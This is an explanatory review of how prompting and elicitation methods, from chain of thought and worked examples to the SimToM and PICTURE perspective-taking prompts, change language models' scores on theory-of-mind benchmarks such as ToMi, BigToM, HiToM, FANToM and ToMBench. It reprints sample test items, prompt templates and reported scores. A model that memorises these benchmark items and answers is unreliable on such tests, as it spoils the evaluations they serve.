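# How prompting and elicitation change language models' theory-of-mind scores

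## The tests and the ways of asking

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or intend, and to use that to predict their actions. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s by telling them short stories and asking about the characters. Researchers now give similar stories to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In the best-known story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the ball?

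In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for the ball, the reader should say the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move it and has no reason to think that it has moved. A reader who answers from the ball's actual location, which Sally doesn't know, will say the box. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith created the Sally-Anne version in 1985.

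A false-belief question is about a character whose belief no longer matches the facts, so answering from the facts gives the wrong answer. If Sally instead stays and watches Anne move the ball, the same question becomes a true-belief question, because her belief matches the facts, and the right answer is the box. True-belief questions serve as controls. A model that always names the first container in the story would get Sally's false-belief question right without considering what she knows, but it would fail the control. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, therefore credit a model with a false-belief item only if it also answers the true-belief version correctly.

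The order of a question is the number of nested mental states in it. "Where is the ball?" is zeroth-order, "Where does Sally think the ball is?" is first-order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" is second-order. In the basic story, both belief questions have the same answer, the basket, so a model can ignore Anne and still be right. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) made the answers differ with a story in which Sally sees where the object has gone, but Anne doesn't know that Sally saw it. Sally will look in the new place, but Anne expects her to look in the old one. Models seem to ignore the outermost mental state. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that 72.4% of the second-order answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, repeated its first-order answer, although the correct answers are the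 same in only 30.9% of cases.

### One item, five ways of asking

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. Here is the Sally story as a test item with two answer options:

> Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. Sally puts the ball in the basket. Sally leaves the kitchen. Anne moves the ball to the box. Sally comes back. Where will Sally look for the ball? (a) in the basket (b) in the box

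The simplest way to use it is to add nothing but an instruction about the form of the answer:

> Answer with a or b and nothing else.

This is a zero-shot prompt, meaning it contains no worked examples. The short instruction at the end also keeps the model from writing anything before it answers. The prompts for two common test sets in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) end this way.

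An evaluator can instead invite the model to reason:

> Let's think step by step. Then give your answer as a or b.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, prompted by an instruction or an example. A model produces text in sequence, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot change it. Yet the sample step-by-step prompt that He and colleagues print instructs the model to answer first and explain afterwards. Results from such a prompt are weak evidence of how reasoning affects the answer, even if they are labelled "chain of thought".

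Another option is to put solved items in front of the real one:

> Tom puts the key in the drawer and goes out. Mia moves the key to the shelf. Tom comes back. Where will Tom look for the key? Answer: in the drawer.
>
> Lena puts the cup in the sink. Omar moves the cup to the cupboard while Lena watches. Where will Lena look for the cup? Answer: in the cupboard.
>
> [The Sally item follows.]

A few-shot prompt gives the model solved examples before the test question. The choice of examples affects what the test measures. If one example is a false-belief item and another is a true-belief item, the model can't match both by always naming the object's first location or always naming its last. Gandhi and colleagues used a single example, from a false-belief item. The examples can also include written-out reasoning, which makes the prompt both few-shot and chain-of-thought.

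A perspective-taking prompt makes the model state what the character knows before it answers about the character. In the version by Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, this takes two separate requests. The evaluator first sends the story without the final question and adds:

> Which events does Sally know about?

If the model does this well, it returns the story without the sentence about Anne moving the ball. The evaluator then drops the original story and sends the model's shortened one:

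> Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. Sally puts the ball in the basket. Sally leaves the kitchen. Sally comes back. You are Sally. Where will Sally look for the ball? (a) in the basket (b) in the box

The box now appears only among the options. For some stories, Wilf and colleagues also added rules to the first request, such as that characters know what happens in a room while they are in it but not what happens there after they leave.

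The last way of asking is to give a reasoning model the plain question. These models are trained to produce a long chain of thought by default before they answer, so the prompt needs no extra wording. The evaluator can set the reasoning budget, which is a limit or effort level on how much the model may think. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, did this in two ways. For OpenAI's reasoning models, they changed the built-in effort setting. For models with open weights, they capped the number of tokens (word pieces) the model could use for thinking. When a model reached the cap, they inserted the marker that ends its thinking, and it had to answer from the reasoning it had produced so far. Some models, such as the Qwen3 series, can run with thinking switched on or off, so an evaluator can compare both modes on the same weights.

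Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability it has. An elicitation setting is the combination of prompt, examples, reasoning budget, answer format and scoring rule used to run a test. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) varies the setting by presenting the same Sally–Anne item in several templates, including one that asks a plain question and one that asks the model to judge statements true or false step by step.

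Settings whose names differ by one feature often differ in other ways too. Wilf and colleagues compare a plain prompt with a step-by-step prompt, but the step-by-step prompt also tells the model to always pick an option. They score refusals as errors, and the Llama models they tested often refused. Part of a change in score between the two prompts may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than from reasoning.

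The testing conditions also vary for human participants. Gandhi and colleagues gave theirs instructions and a demonstration example, and argue that a fair comparison gives models similar support. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, gave people no examples. When a model is reported to fall short of humans, the two may therefore have been tested under different conditions.

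### The test sets

Six test sets recur in the experiments on prompting.

Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published ToMi in 2019. It consists of Sally–Anne stories that a script generates from templates, with extra characters and sentences as distractions. According to *TimeToM* (2024), ToMi's questions cover where the object really is, where it was at the beginning, and first- and second-order beliefs about its location. Some of the second-order questions had wrong answer labels, and Sclar, Kumar and colleagues corrected them in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023).

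Gandhi and colleagues built the BigToM test set by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates and making 5,000 items from them, in more natural language than ToMi's. In one story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The questions are about what the barista believes, what she will do, or, in the hardest version, what she must have believed given what she did.

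HiToM, also written HI-TOM (He and colleagues), extends the Sally–Anne plot to five characters and up to three chapters, with questions of orders zero to four. A fourth-order question has the form "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?" In half of the stories, characters also make false claims about the object, in public or in private. Each prompt lists assumptions about who trusts whom.

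FANToM uses 256 conversations instead of narrated stories. A character leaves, the others go on talking, and the character returns without knowing what they said. For each piece of information the character missed, Kim and colleagues ask six types of question, all of which depend on who knows it. On their strictest scores, a model gets credit only when it answers every question in the set correctly.

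ToMATO (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) also consists of conversations, in this case between two language models playing characters with assigned goals and personalities. Before each utterance, the speaking model writes a thought that the other model cannot see, and the correct answers come from these thoughts. The 5,400 questions cover first- and second-order beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

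ToMBench is the broadest of the six. Chen and colleagues wrote its 2,860 questions from scratch, in Chinese and English, to cover eight psychological tasks and 31 abilities, such as recognizing hints, irony and social blunders.

| Test set | Answer format | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Open answer in the original; two options in later versions | 50% with two options |
| BigToM | Two options | 50%; 25% if the true- and false-belief versions must both be right |
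| HiToM | Up to 15 options | About 6.7% with 15 options |
| FANToM | Two options, yes/no, lists of names, free text | 50% on the two-option belief question; close to zero on a full set |
| ToMATO | Four options | 25% |
| ToMBench | Two options for yes/no questions, four for explanations | 50% or 25%, depending on the question |

The chance level changes what a score means. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with chance level *c*. Its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A model that scores 60% would then know 20% of the answers if each question has two options, about 47% if it has four, and about 57% if it has 15.

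Nominal chance levels are a simplification, because models do not guess blindly. In the sample HiToM prompt that He and colleagues print, the story mentions only three of the 15 containers on the answer list. A model that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time, far above the nominal 6.7%. On ToMATO, Shinoda and colleagues found that picking the option that shares the most words with the question, which requires no understanding, scores 36.8%. Chance is 25%, and people scored 87.3%. Scores can also fall below chance if a model refuses to answer or consistently answers from the facts instead of the character's belief. A model that always answers from the facts would score zero on two-option false-belief questions, where chance is 50%.

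Open answers avoid the problem of guessing but need more careful grading. Wilf and colleagues report a ToMi answer that placed a melon in the front yard, where both possible containers stood, which was not false but could not be counted as correct. They added the two containers to the question as options because they judged that the open format made the models look worse than they were. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compares 11 models with children aged 7 to 10, follows a second-order question with "Why?" so that the explanation can show whether a correct answer rests on the character's knowledge.

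The scoring rule can matter as much as the format. Besides ordinary accuracy, He and colleagues report a joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also got all lower-order questions about the same story right. Gandhi and colleagues score each BigToM false-belief item together with its control, while Wilf and colleagues average accuracy on the false-belief items alone. The two papers' figures for the same model are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same prompt.

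Changing the prompt can change the score substantially. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4's scores under two of the prompts that Wilf and colleagues tried differ by 62 percentage points. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes two hypotheses that could explain a low score under a plain question. The model may lack some of the reasoning it needs, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it consistently when asked in the standard way. The Sally item has the same correct answer under all five ways of asking, but the scores may differ, which leaves open which score should count as the model's.

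## Experiments that add reasoning instructions or worked examples

Early critics of language models' theory of mind mostly tested the models with a plain question or with solved examples that showed no reasoning. Moghaddam and Honey (2023) suspected that such tests understated the models' abilities, so in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* they measured how much scores rose with better prompts. These prompts raised GPT-4's score from 79% to 100% on stories where people scored 87%.

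The test used 16 short stories about people, adapted from a set that neuroscientists use to find the brain areas involved in theory of mind. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later puts them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes her shoes are under her dress when she gets ready for the dance, and the answer is yes. Another 16 "photo" stories served as a comparison. Most also involve outdated information, but the questions aren't about anyone's beliefs. In one, a traffic camera photographs a black car, someone then paints the car red, and the question is whether the camera shows a black car.

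Moghaddam and Honey gave the belief stories to four OpenAI models with four different prompts. The first was the plain question, and the second added "Let's think step by step". The third put two solved stories with written-out reasoning before the question, and the fourth combined these stories with the step-by-step instruction. Each model answered each story 20 times under each prompt, for 320 answers per condition. Moghaddam and Honey capped the answers at 150 tokens and marked them by hand.

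| Model | Plain question | Solved stories plus "step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50% | 91% |
| Davinci-3 | 63% | 83% |
| Davinci-2 | about 68% | no gain |

The instruction and the solved stories did not help every model equally. The instruction alone added 10 points for GPT-4 but only 6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the solved stories alone added 25 points, and the two together added 41. Davinci-2 was the only one of the four models that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide training. Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training may allow a model to benefit from such prompts, but a single model is weak evidence for this.

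The human score is only a rough benchmark for the models. The 125 online participants had 18 seconds to read each story and then answered from memory on a new screen, while the models still had the story in their prompts when they answered. Moghaddam and Honey advise against comparing the two directly.

### Where the gains came from

GPT-3.5-Turbo started so low mainly because it hedged. Moghaddam and Honey found that it usually erred by replying that the story did not contain enough information, which they marked as incorrect. A model that hedges on half of the questions can't score above 50%, however well it follows the stories. Both solved stories end with a firm conclusion, which shows the model that it should commit to an answer. Part of the 41-point gain therefore comes from hedging less, but the published scores are not enough to determine how much.

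The marking rule for hedged replies was also hard to apply consistently. A reply that Sarah's belief was unclear counted as correct if it explained that her belief depended on whether her sister had told her, but wrong if it gave no reason. Moghaddam and Honey report that only a small portion of the answers were borderline in this way, and that most of those came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

GPT-4 rarely hedged, so its gain needs a different explanation. The gain also rests on very few stories. For a follow-up experiment, Moghaddam and Honey picked out the four stories that GPT-4 got wrong under the plain question, on which it averaged 16%. Those four account for its entire shortfall from a perfect score (4 × 0.84 / 16 = 0.21). GPT-4 was already right almost every time on the other 12. Similarly, Davinci-3 failed six stories in all 20 runs, which is enough to explain its starting score of 63%.

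Repeated runs of a story thus gave nearly the same result, so the 320 answers carry little more information than 16 would. The paper's significance tests treat each run as a separate participant, so they show that the gain would probably recur on these 16 stories, but not that it would hold on new ones. GPT-4 improved on four of the 16 stories and got worse on none. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

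### What the worked examples give away

In one of the two solved stories, Anne leaves lasagna in a blue dish, and while she is out Ian eats it and refills the dish with spaghetti. The question is whether Anne thinks the dish contains spaghetti. In the other, some girls put ice cream in the freezer and go to sleep, and a power cut melts it overnight. The question is whether they believe it has melted when they get up. Both are false-belief questions with the answer no, and the written reasoning for both is that the characters don't know about the event because they missed it. A model could raise its score by copying the answer or the rule, without working out what anyone believes.

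A model that copied the "no" from the solved examples would score 50% on the 16 test stories, because the correct answer is yes for eight and no for the other eight. A model that always applied the rule that the character doesn't know what happened would score 63%, because the rule gives the right answer for ten stories. In the other six, the character sees the outcome or finds it out. For example, a bear drinks some campers' soda during the night, and in the morning they open the cooler and find the soda gone. All three of the models that improved scored above 63%. Moghaddam and Honey similarly argue that simple copying can't explain the scores, because some of the stories need a different line of reasoning from the solved examples.

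That rules out a model that applies the rule blindly, but not one that applies it where it fits and otherwise answers as it did before. The rule fits all four stories behind GPT-4's gain. In one, Lisa leaves Jacob asleep on the beach, a wave wakes him after she has gone, and the model is asked whether Lisa believes he is asleep. The six stories that would have exposed the rule are among the 12 that GPT-4 already answered correctly. The test has no true-belief version of the Lisa story, where she looks back and sees Jacob get up. If the solved stories had made GPT-4 too quick to conclude that people don't know things, such a version could reveal it. Altered stories, which change one such detail, test for this directly.

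Moghaddam and Honey did try to separate copying from reasoning. They went back to the stories that had defeated the plain question, four for GPT-4 and six for Davinci-3, and tried three kinds of solved examples:

- the original false-belief stories;
- photo stories, such as one about an old map that shows an island as it was before the water rose;
- everyday inferences with no question about beliefs, such as one in which Lucy takes her roommate's lunch by mistake, so the roommate has no lunch.

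All three kinds of example raised both models' scores. The everyday examples are the most informative because their answers follow from what actually happened, so a model can't learn from them that an absent character doesn't know something. The photo examples are a weaker control because an old map shows the island as it used to be, much as Anne believes that the dish contains what it used to contain.

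The control shows that a gain does not require solved false-belief stories, but it does not show what causes the gain. Moghaddam and Honey conclude that the examples prompt the models to reason step by step, which improves their accuracy. But they had chosen the test stories because the models failed them, so the scores had little room to fall, and almost any change to the prompt might have raised some of them. They also did not test solved stories that gave only the answers, which would have separated the effect of the reasoning from the effect of having examples. They cite earlier work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which examples without reasoning left scores low, but that work used different questions and an older model.

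Another check used the false-belief examples and the step-by-step instruction on eight new stories that don't ask about beliefs. Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved on these too, while GPT-4 was already at 100%, so the benefit is probably not specific to theory of mind. However, the check does little to rule out copying, because the answer to at least six of the eight questions is "no" and a model that copied "no" from the examples would score at least 75%.

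### Chain of thought on larger test sets

Other researchers tested the instruction to reason without worked examples. Shapira, Levy and colleagues did this in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind* (2023), using random samples from ToMi and from SocialIQa, a test about people's motives and feelings in everyday situations. The HiToM, FANToM and ToMBench papers include similar comparisons. The table shows the results for GPT-4, though the studies used different versions of it.

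| Test | Plain question | With an instruction to reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16 belief stories (Moghaddam and Honey) | 79% | about 89% |
| HiToM (He and colleagues) | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| FANToM, full question sets (Kim and colleagues) | 12.3% | 26.6% |
| ToMBench, English (Chen and colleagues) | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| ToMi sample (Shapira and colleagues) | 70% | 73% |
| SocialIQa sample (Shapira and colleagues) | 79% | 72% |

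On HiToM, the effect of chain-of-thought prompting ranged from a gain of 8 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to a loss of 2.3 for Guanaco, an open model. In the stories where characters make false claims, three of the four models did worse with chain of thought, though GPT-4 lost only about a tenth of a point. He and colleagues suggest that a false claim can enter the reasoning at any added step, and that the error then carries into later steps. This can't be the cause if they always had the models answer before explaining, as in the sample prompt they print.

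On FANToM, chain of thought raised GPT-4's score on full question sets from 12.3% to 26.6%, while people scored 87.5%. A set counts as correct only if every answer in it is right, so modest improvements on individual questions produce a large relative increase in this score. If the five question types it covers were equally hard and independent, a rise from about 66% to 77% on each would be enough to produce GPT-4's gain.

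When Kim and colleagues asked models to list everyone who knew a piece of information in FANToM, chain of thought made most models less likely to include people who didn't know it, but more likely to leave out people who did. Part of the change was therefore a general shift towards concluding that people don't know things. That shift would look like an improvement on a test made up only of false-belief questions. FANToM's list questions penalize both kinds of error, and the results were mixed. GPT-4's score on one type of list question rose from 36.4% to 63.6%, while ChatGPT's fell from 43.9% to 36.1%. The paper prints almost identical chain-of-thought results for Mistral and Llama-2, so its figures for those models are less reliable.

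Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on ToMBench. Prompting models to reason before answering appears to have made almost no difference overall. The average score of ten models on the English questions went from 54.4% to 54.6%. Scores for individual abilities changed more, rising by about 7 points on questions about what characters know and falling by more than 3 on questions about desires and about 1 on questions about beliefs.

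Both ToMBench prompts also require the model to pick an option, at random if the story doesn't seem to contain enough information. This removes the hedging that accounted for much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's low starting score in Moghaddam and Honey's experiment. Two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo gained only 1.3 and 1.4 points from chain of thought on ToMBench, compared with 6 points from the step-by-step instruction in the earlier experiment. The questions differ too much to attribute the whole difference to hedging, but a smaller gain is what one would expect if hedging mattered.

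In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, three models each gained 3 or 4 points on ToMi. With 400 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so these gains could be chance. Wilf and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's ToMi score fall under a step-by-step prompt. GPT-4's 7-point drop on SocialIQa is less likely to be chance. On the same questions, the older models Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved by 8 and 2 points. One possible reason for GPT-4's drop is that the questions are about the most natural reaction to a situation, and reasoning can lead a model that already identifies it well to choose a less likely one.

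### How written reasoning helps and misleads

With a plain question, a model has to work out who saw what before it produces the first word of its answer. With chain of thought, it can write the intermediate results down, and each one becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. On the Sally story, useful reasoning follows Sally:

> Sally puts the ball in the basket, so she knows it is there. She leaves. Anne moves the ball to the box, but Sally is not in the room. Sally comes back, and nobody has told her about the move. She will look in the basket.

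By the last sentence, the relevant facts are in the lines just before it, so the model no longer has to search the story for what Sally saw. This should matter more when a story has several characters and moves, or when the obvious answer is wrong.

One group of questions in ToMBench shows the second case. In one of them, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station and knows nothing about plants. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground, and the story compares these movements to flowers in the wind and people smelling them. The question asks what Tinklo might be imitating. Because Tinklo doesn't know about flowers, the answer can't be a sunflower or a person smelling a rose, but the story's wording strongly suggests both. On the 30 English questions of this kind, Chen and colleagues found that chain of thought raised the score of one version of GPT-4 from 3.3% to 23.3%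 and that of another from 26.7% to 46.7%. People scored 93.3%.

Reasoning misleads when it follows the object instead of the character:

> The ball starts in the basket. Anne moves it to the box, so the ball is now in the box. Sally comes back for the ball. She will look in the box.

Every sentence except the last is true. The model has written down the ball's actual location just before answering, which makes the wrong answer more likely. Moghaddam and Honey print an incorrect reply with the same problem. It lists the events in order and concludes that Sarah would not assume her shoes are under her dress, because her sister moved them. Another reply correctly notes that Sarah doesn't know where her shoes are now, but still gives the wrong answer. Moghaddam and Honey repeatedly saw GPT-3.5 models reason correctly and then fail to draw the conclusion.

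Models can also fail higher-order questions by skipping levels of belief. He et al. read 300 explanations by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that this happened often. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 named the place where Jack himself last saw it, which answers a first-order question instead. A reader who checks only whether the steps in such an explanation are plausible may miss the error.

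Shapira and colleagues warn that chain of thought and similar methods can guide a model too far by revealing the structure of the task. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. The concern applies even when the reasoning is correct. Two solved stories in which an absent character doesn't know what happened reveal much more of the task's structure than "Let's think step by step," which would suit a math problem just as well.

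### Newer models

Gong and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning models in 2026 and found that chain of thought raised the scores of the non-reasoning ones. The 2023 results showed an effect in the same direction.

Gains as large as those in Moghaddam and Honey's experiment are less likely on simple false-belief stories, because models' scores without added prompting leave less room for improvement. On ToMBench's 200 questions about moved objects, for example, both versions of GPT-4 scored 100% in Chinese without any instruction to reason, so the instruction could not raise their scores. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models scored higher when their reasoning was limited in length.

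## Ablation experiments on perspective-taking prompts

Perspective-taking prompts are meant to keep a model reasoning about what a character knows rather than where an object actually is. An ablation removes or replaces one part of the prompting method to measure how the score changes.

### SimToM

Wilf and colleagues named their method SimToM after simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining being in their place. In SimToM, the method used in the Sally example, the model first filters the story to what the character knows. Then, in a separate call, it answers the question from the filtered text alone.

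A short program reads the character's name from a fixed position in the question, which on ToMi is the third word. In "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the ball?" it reads "Anne", so the model filters the story for Anne alone and still has to work out Sally's view when it answers.

The ToMi sample had 1,000 questions, of which 400 were false-belief and 400 true-belief. The other 200 asked where the object was at the start or at the end. Each question had two answer options.

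| Model | Questions | Plain | Chain of thought | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | False-belief | 67.25% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | True-belief | 54.25% | 77.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4 | False-belief | 25.5% | 74.25% | 87.75% |
| GPT-4 | True-belief | 90.75% | 61.75% | 81.75% |

On first-order questions with the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 2% of the false-belief items and 99.5% of the true-belief items right, so its low score came from naming the object's actual location almost every time. With SimToM, it got 95% of the false-belief items right and still got 92.5% of the true-belief controls right, so the improvement is real.

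GPT-3.5-Turbo's improvement is less convincing. It gained about 14 points on false-belief questions and lost about 3 on true-belief questions, where it was already close to chance. Chain of thought made GPT-3.5-Turbo more likely to answer with the object's actual location and GPT-4 less likely to, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

Extra general-purpose reasoning did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the false-belief questions. When Wilf and colleagues sampled several chains of thought and took the most common answer, the model scored 33.5%. With Tree of Thoughts, which explores several branching lines of reasoning, it scored 25.75%.

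### What the SimToM ablations isolate

Wilf and colleagues ran their ablations on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The last row of the table comes from an appendix experiment in which the chain-of-thought prompt also included SimToM's rules about who knows what.

| Variant | ToMi false-belief | All ToMi questions |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| Filtering and answering in one prompt | 58.75% | 67.5% |
| Two steps of generic reasoning | 31.75% | 46.8% |
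| SimToM with three in-domain examples | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| Stories filtered by people | 96% | 82% |
| Chain of thought with SimToM's rules | 78.75% | 66.6% |

This variant uses one prompt instead of two to test whether filtering and answering need separate calls. The score fell by 22 points, but the whole story was still in the prompt when the model answered, so the test does not separate the effect of the extra call from the effect of hiding events. The wording may also have lowered the score, because a request for the sentences that "only" the character knows about could be read as a request for events that nobody else knows. On BigToM, the same variant scored 58.75% on true-belief questions, compared with 91.75% for a plain question. A drop that large on easy questions suggests that the model misinterpreted the prompt.

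The two-step generic reasoning ablation first asks the model to think step by step, then asks it in a second call to answer given that reasoning. This tests whether a second call helps regardless of what the first one does. It evidently doesn't, but the score is suspiciously low. The model scored below the 50% chance level across all ToMi questions. A fifth of those questions only ask where the object is or was, and the model got all of them right when simply asked the question. Some answers were probably lost between the two steps.

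**Three in-domain examples** show the model ToMi stories together with the events that a character knows. They demonstrate filtering but contain no belief questions, so they test whether better filtering leads to better answers. The false-belief score rose by 4.5 points and the true-belief score by almost 12. On BigToM, the false-belief score rose from 70.5% to 90.5%, but the prompt for that test set also reveals how its stories are built. It tells the model to find the sentence that describes the unexpected change, check whether the character notices the change, and, if not, keep only what comes before that sentence.

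**Stories filtered by people.** Four paid annotators filtered the stories without seeing the questions. Any remaining errors must come from the answering step, though it is debatable how much of the model's work the annotators had done. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 96% on false-belief questions but 82% on all ToMi questions. If false-belief questions made up 40% of this sample, as in the main one, the model averaged about 73% on the rest. If it also got every question about the object's location right, as it did with SimToM, it scored only about 59% on true-belief questions.

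Wilf and colleagues attribute the lower overall score to question types that don't test this kind of simulation. But a correctly filtered true-belief story contains everything needed to answer the question. With good filtering, the model answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly but did poorly on the controls.

The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt has no rules about what characters know. Adding SimToM's rules raised its false-belief score from 34.0% to 78.75%, which cut SimToM's lead from 47 points to about 2. With 400 questions, a gap that small could be due to chance.

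The rules raised the overall score by only 2.5 points, and Wilf and colleagues conclude that they make no difference. But the overall score changed little because a gain on false-belief questions was mostly offset by losses on true-belief questions, where the score fell from 77.5% to 48.0%, and on location questions. The rules account for most of SimToM's advantage over chain of thought on false-belief questions. SimToM still leads by 6 points overall, and about two thirds of that lead comes from questions about the object's location that involve no one's beliefs.

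Outside these test sets, taking a character's perspective often means adding information as well as removing it. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a test based on everyday writing. In one, a blogger wonders why a romantic interest hasn't replied. GPT-3.5-Turbo added the possibility that the person was busy with schoolwork, which it needed to answer correctly. In other cases it made things up, including one perspective based on an entirely invented premise.

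### PICTURE

Deleting events is risky because the second call can't recover events the first one wrongly removed. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) keeps the story whole and has the model state what the character does not know. The model first receives the story and the question, with instructions to think step by step and state which events the character does and does not know about. A second prompt then requests a final answer based on that reasoning.

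In one example, Liam enters a yard where a radish is in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. SimToM's filter kept Liam's entry and exit but omitted the sentence about the crate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then incorrectly answered "bottle". With PICTURE, the model wrote that Liam knew the radish was in the crate and did not know that Owen had moved it, then answered correctly.

Jeon and Lee checked such outputs by hand for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, GPT-3.5-Turbo treated unknown events as known in 18% of the questions and known events as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, the figures were 2% and 6%. The sample is small, but the difference in the second error is clear, with 15 questions affected under SimToM and 3 under PICTURE.

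Scores rise most on FANToM's belief questions. The table includes PercepToM, another filtering method, described below in the section on other tests.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, false-belief | GPT-4o, true-belief | GPT-3.5-Turbo, false-belief | GPT-3.5-Turbo, true-belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.5% | 89.0% | 10.8% | 96.1% |
| Chain of thought | 76.8% | 85.4% | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| SimToM | 79.6% | 84.5% | 27.0% | 91.8% |
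| PercepToM | 79.4% | 92.7% | 25.3% | 97.6% |
| PICTURE | 91.5% | 79.6% | 58.1% | 77.6% |

Unlike SimToM, PICTURE shows the model the question from the start, lets it reason freely, has it state what the character doesn't know, and deletes nothing. Jeon and Lee ran two ablations on GPT-3.5-Turbo to separate some of these changes. The first kept SimToM's filter but let the model reason step by step before answering. This raised the false-belief score on FANToM from 27.0% to 52.8%, compared with 58.1% for PICTURE, so much of PICTURE's lead over SimToM on FANToM seems to come from ordinary reasoning. On BigToM, the same change raised the score only from 70.4% to 74.2%, while PICTURE reached 86.0%, so the other differences mattered more there.

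The second ablation started with PICTURE's reasoning, then had the model delete everything the character didn't know and answer from what was left. The score fell to 34.6% on FANToM but dropped by less than 2 points on ToMi. Deleting text lowers scores more in a long conversation than in a short list of events.

### Other wordings, models and questions

Jeon and Lee also replaced the sentence in PICTURE that asks what the character knows, again with GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi:

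| Replacement | False-belief score |
|---|---|
| Six wordings of the question about what the character knows | 82.3–83.5% |
| "Completely ignore what {character} thinks." | 76.7% |
| An instruction to give the incorrect answer for the character's perspective | 69.5% |
| Two irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about the weather | 57.2–57.8% |

The exact wording hardly matters as long as the sentence asks about the character's knowledge. The model scored about 26 points higher with a relevant sentence than with the weather remark, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the rules and the instruction to think step by step. But the overall ToMi score rose by only 7 points, so the model must have done worse on the other questions, by almost 6 points on average.

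Surprisingly, an instruction to ignore the character's thoughts works much better than a remark about the weather, perhaps because any mention of the character's perspective makes the model consider it. The weather result is also hard to reconcile with the 78.75% that Wilf and colleagues got from the rules and chain of thought alone, so the size of the rules' effect remains uncertain.

Three newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, also did best with PICTURE on the false-belief questions of all three test sets. PICTURE's lead over the next-best method was 7 to 10 points on ToMi but only about 2 on FANToM, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. These models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how PICTURE would affect the strongest current models.

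The gains were smaller where characters' ignorance matters less. On ToMBench, PICTURE raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score over a plain question by 3.2 points for intentions, 1.9 for desires and 5.6 for non-literal communication such as irony. On HiToM, PICTURE raised the score by 5.5 points on third-order questions and 6.7 on fourth-order ones. The largest gain was on OpenToM, a set of longer stories, where the model's F1 score on one type of first-order location question rose from 43.9 to 85.4. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.) The gain was 11 points on OpenToM's attitude questions, which often include a statement that the character saw everything.

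### Two scores for the same chain-of-thought prompt

For comparison, Jeon and Lee reran the earlier methods with what they describe as Wilf and colleagues' prompts. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.3% with chain of thought, while Wilf and colleagues had reported 34.0%. Compared with a plain question, chain of thought lowers the model's score by 9 points in Jeon and Lee's results and by 33 points in Wilf and colleagues'.

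Something other than the model must have changed between the two papers, because the Llama-2 models, whose weights are fixed, also gained about 15 points on ToMi with chain of thought. A change of model version is still a possible cause for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since OpenAI served several versions under that name. But a different version should have changed other scores too, and the five other false-belief scores that the papers share for this model on ToMi and BigToM all agree to within 3 points.

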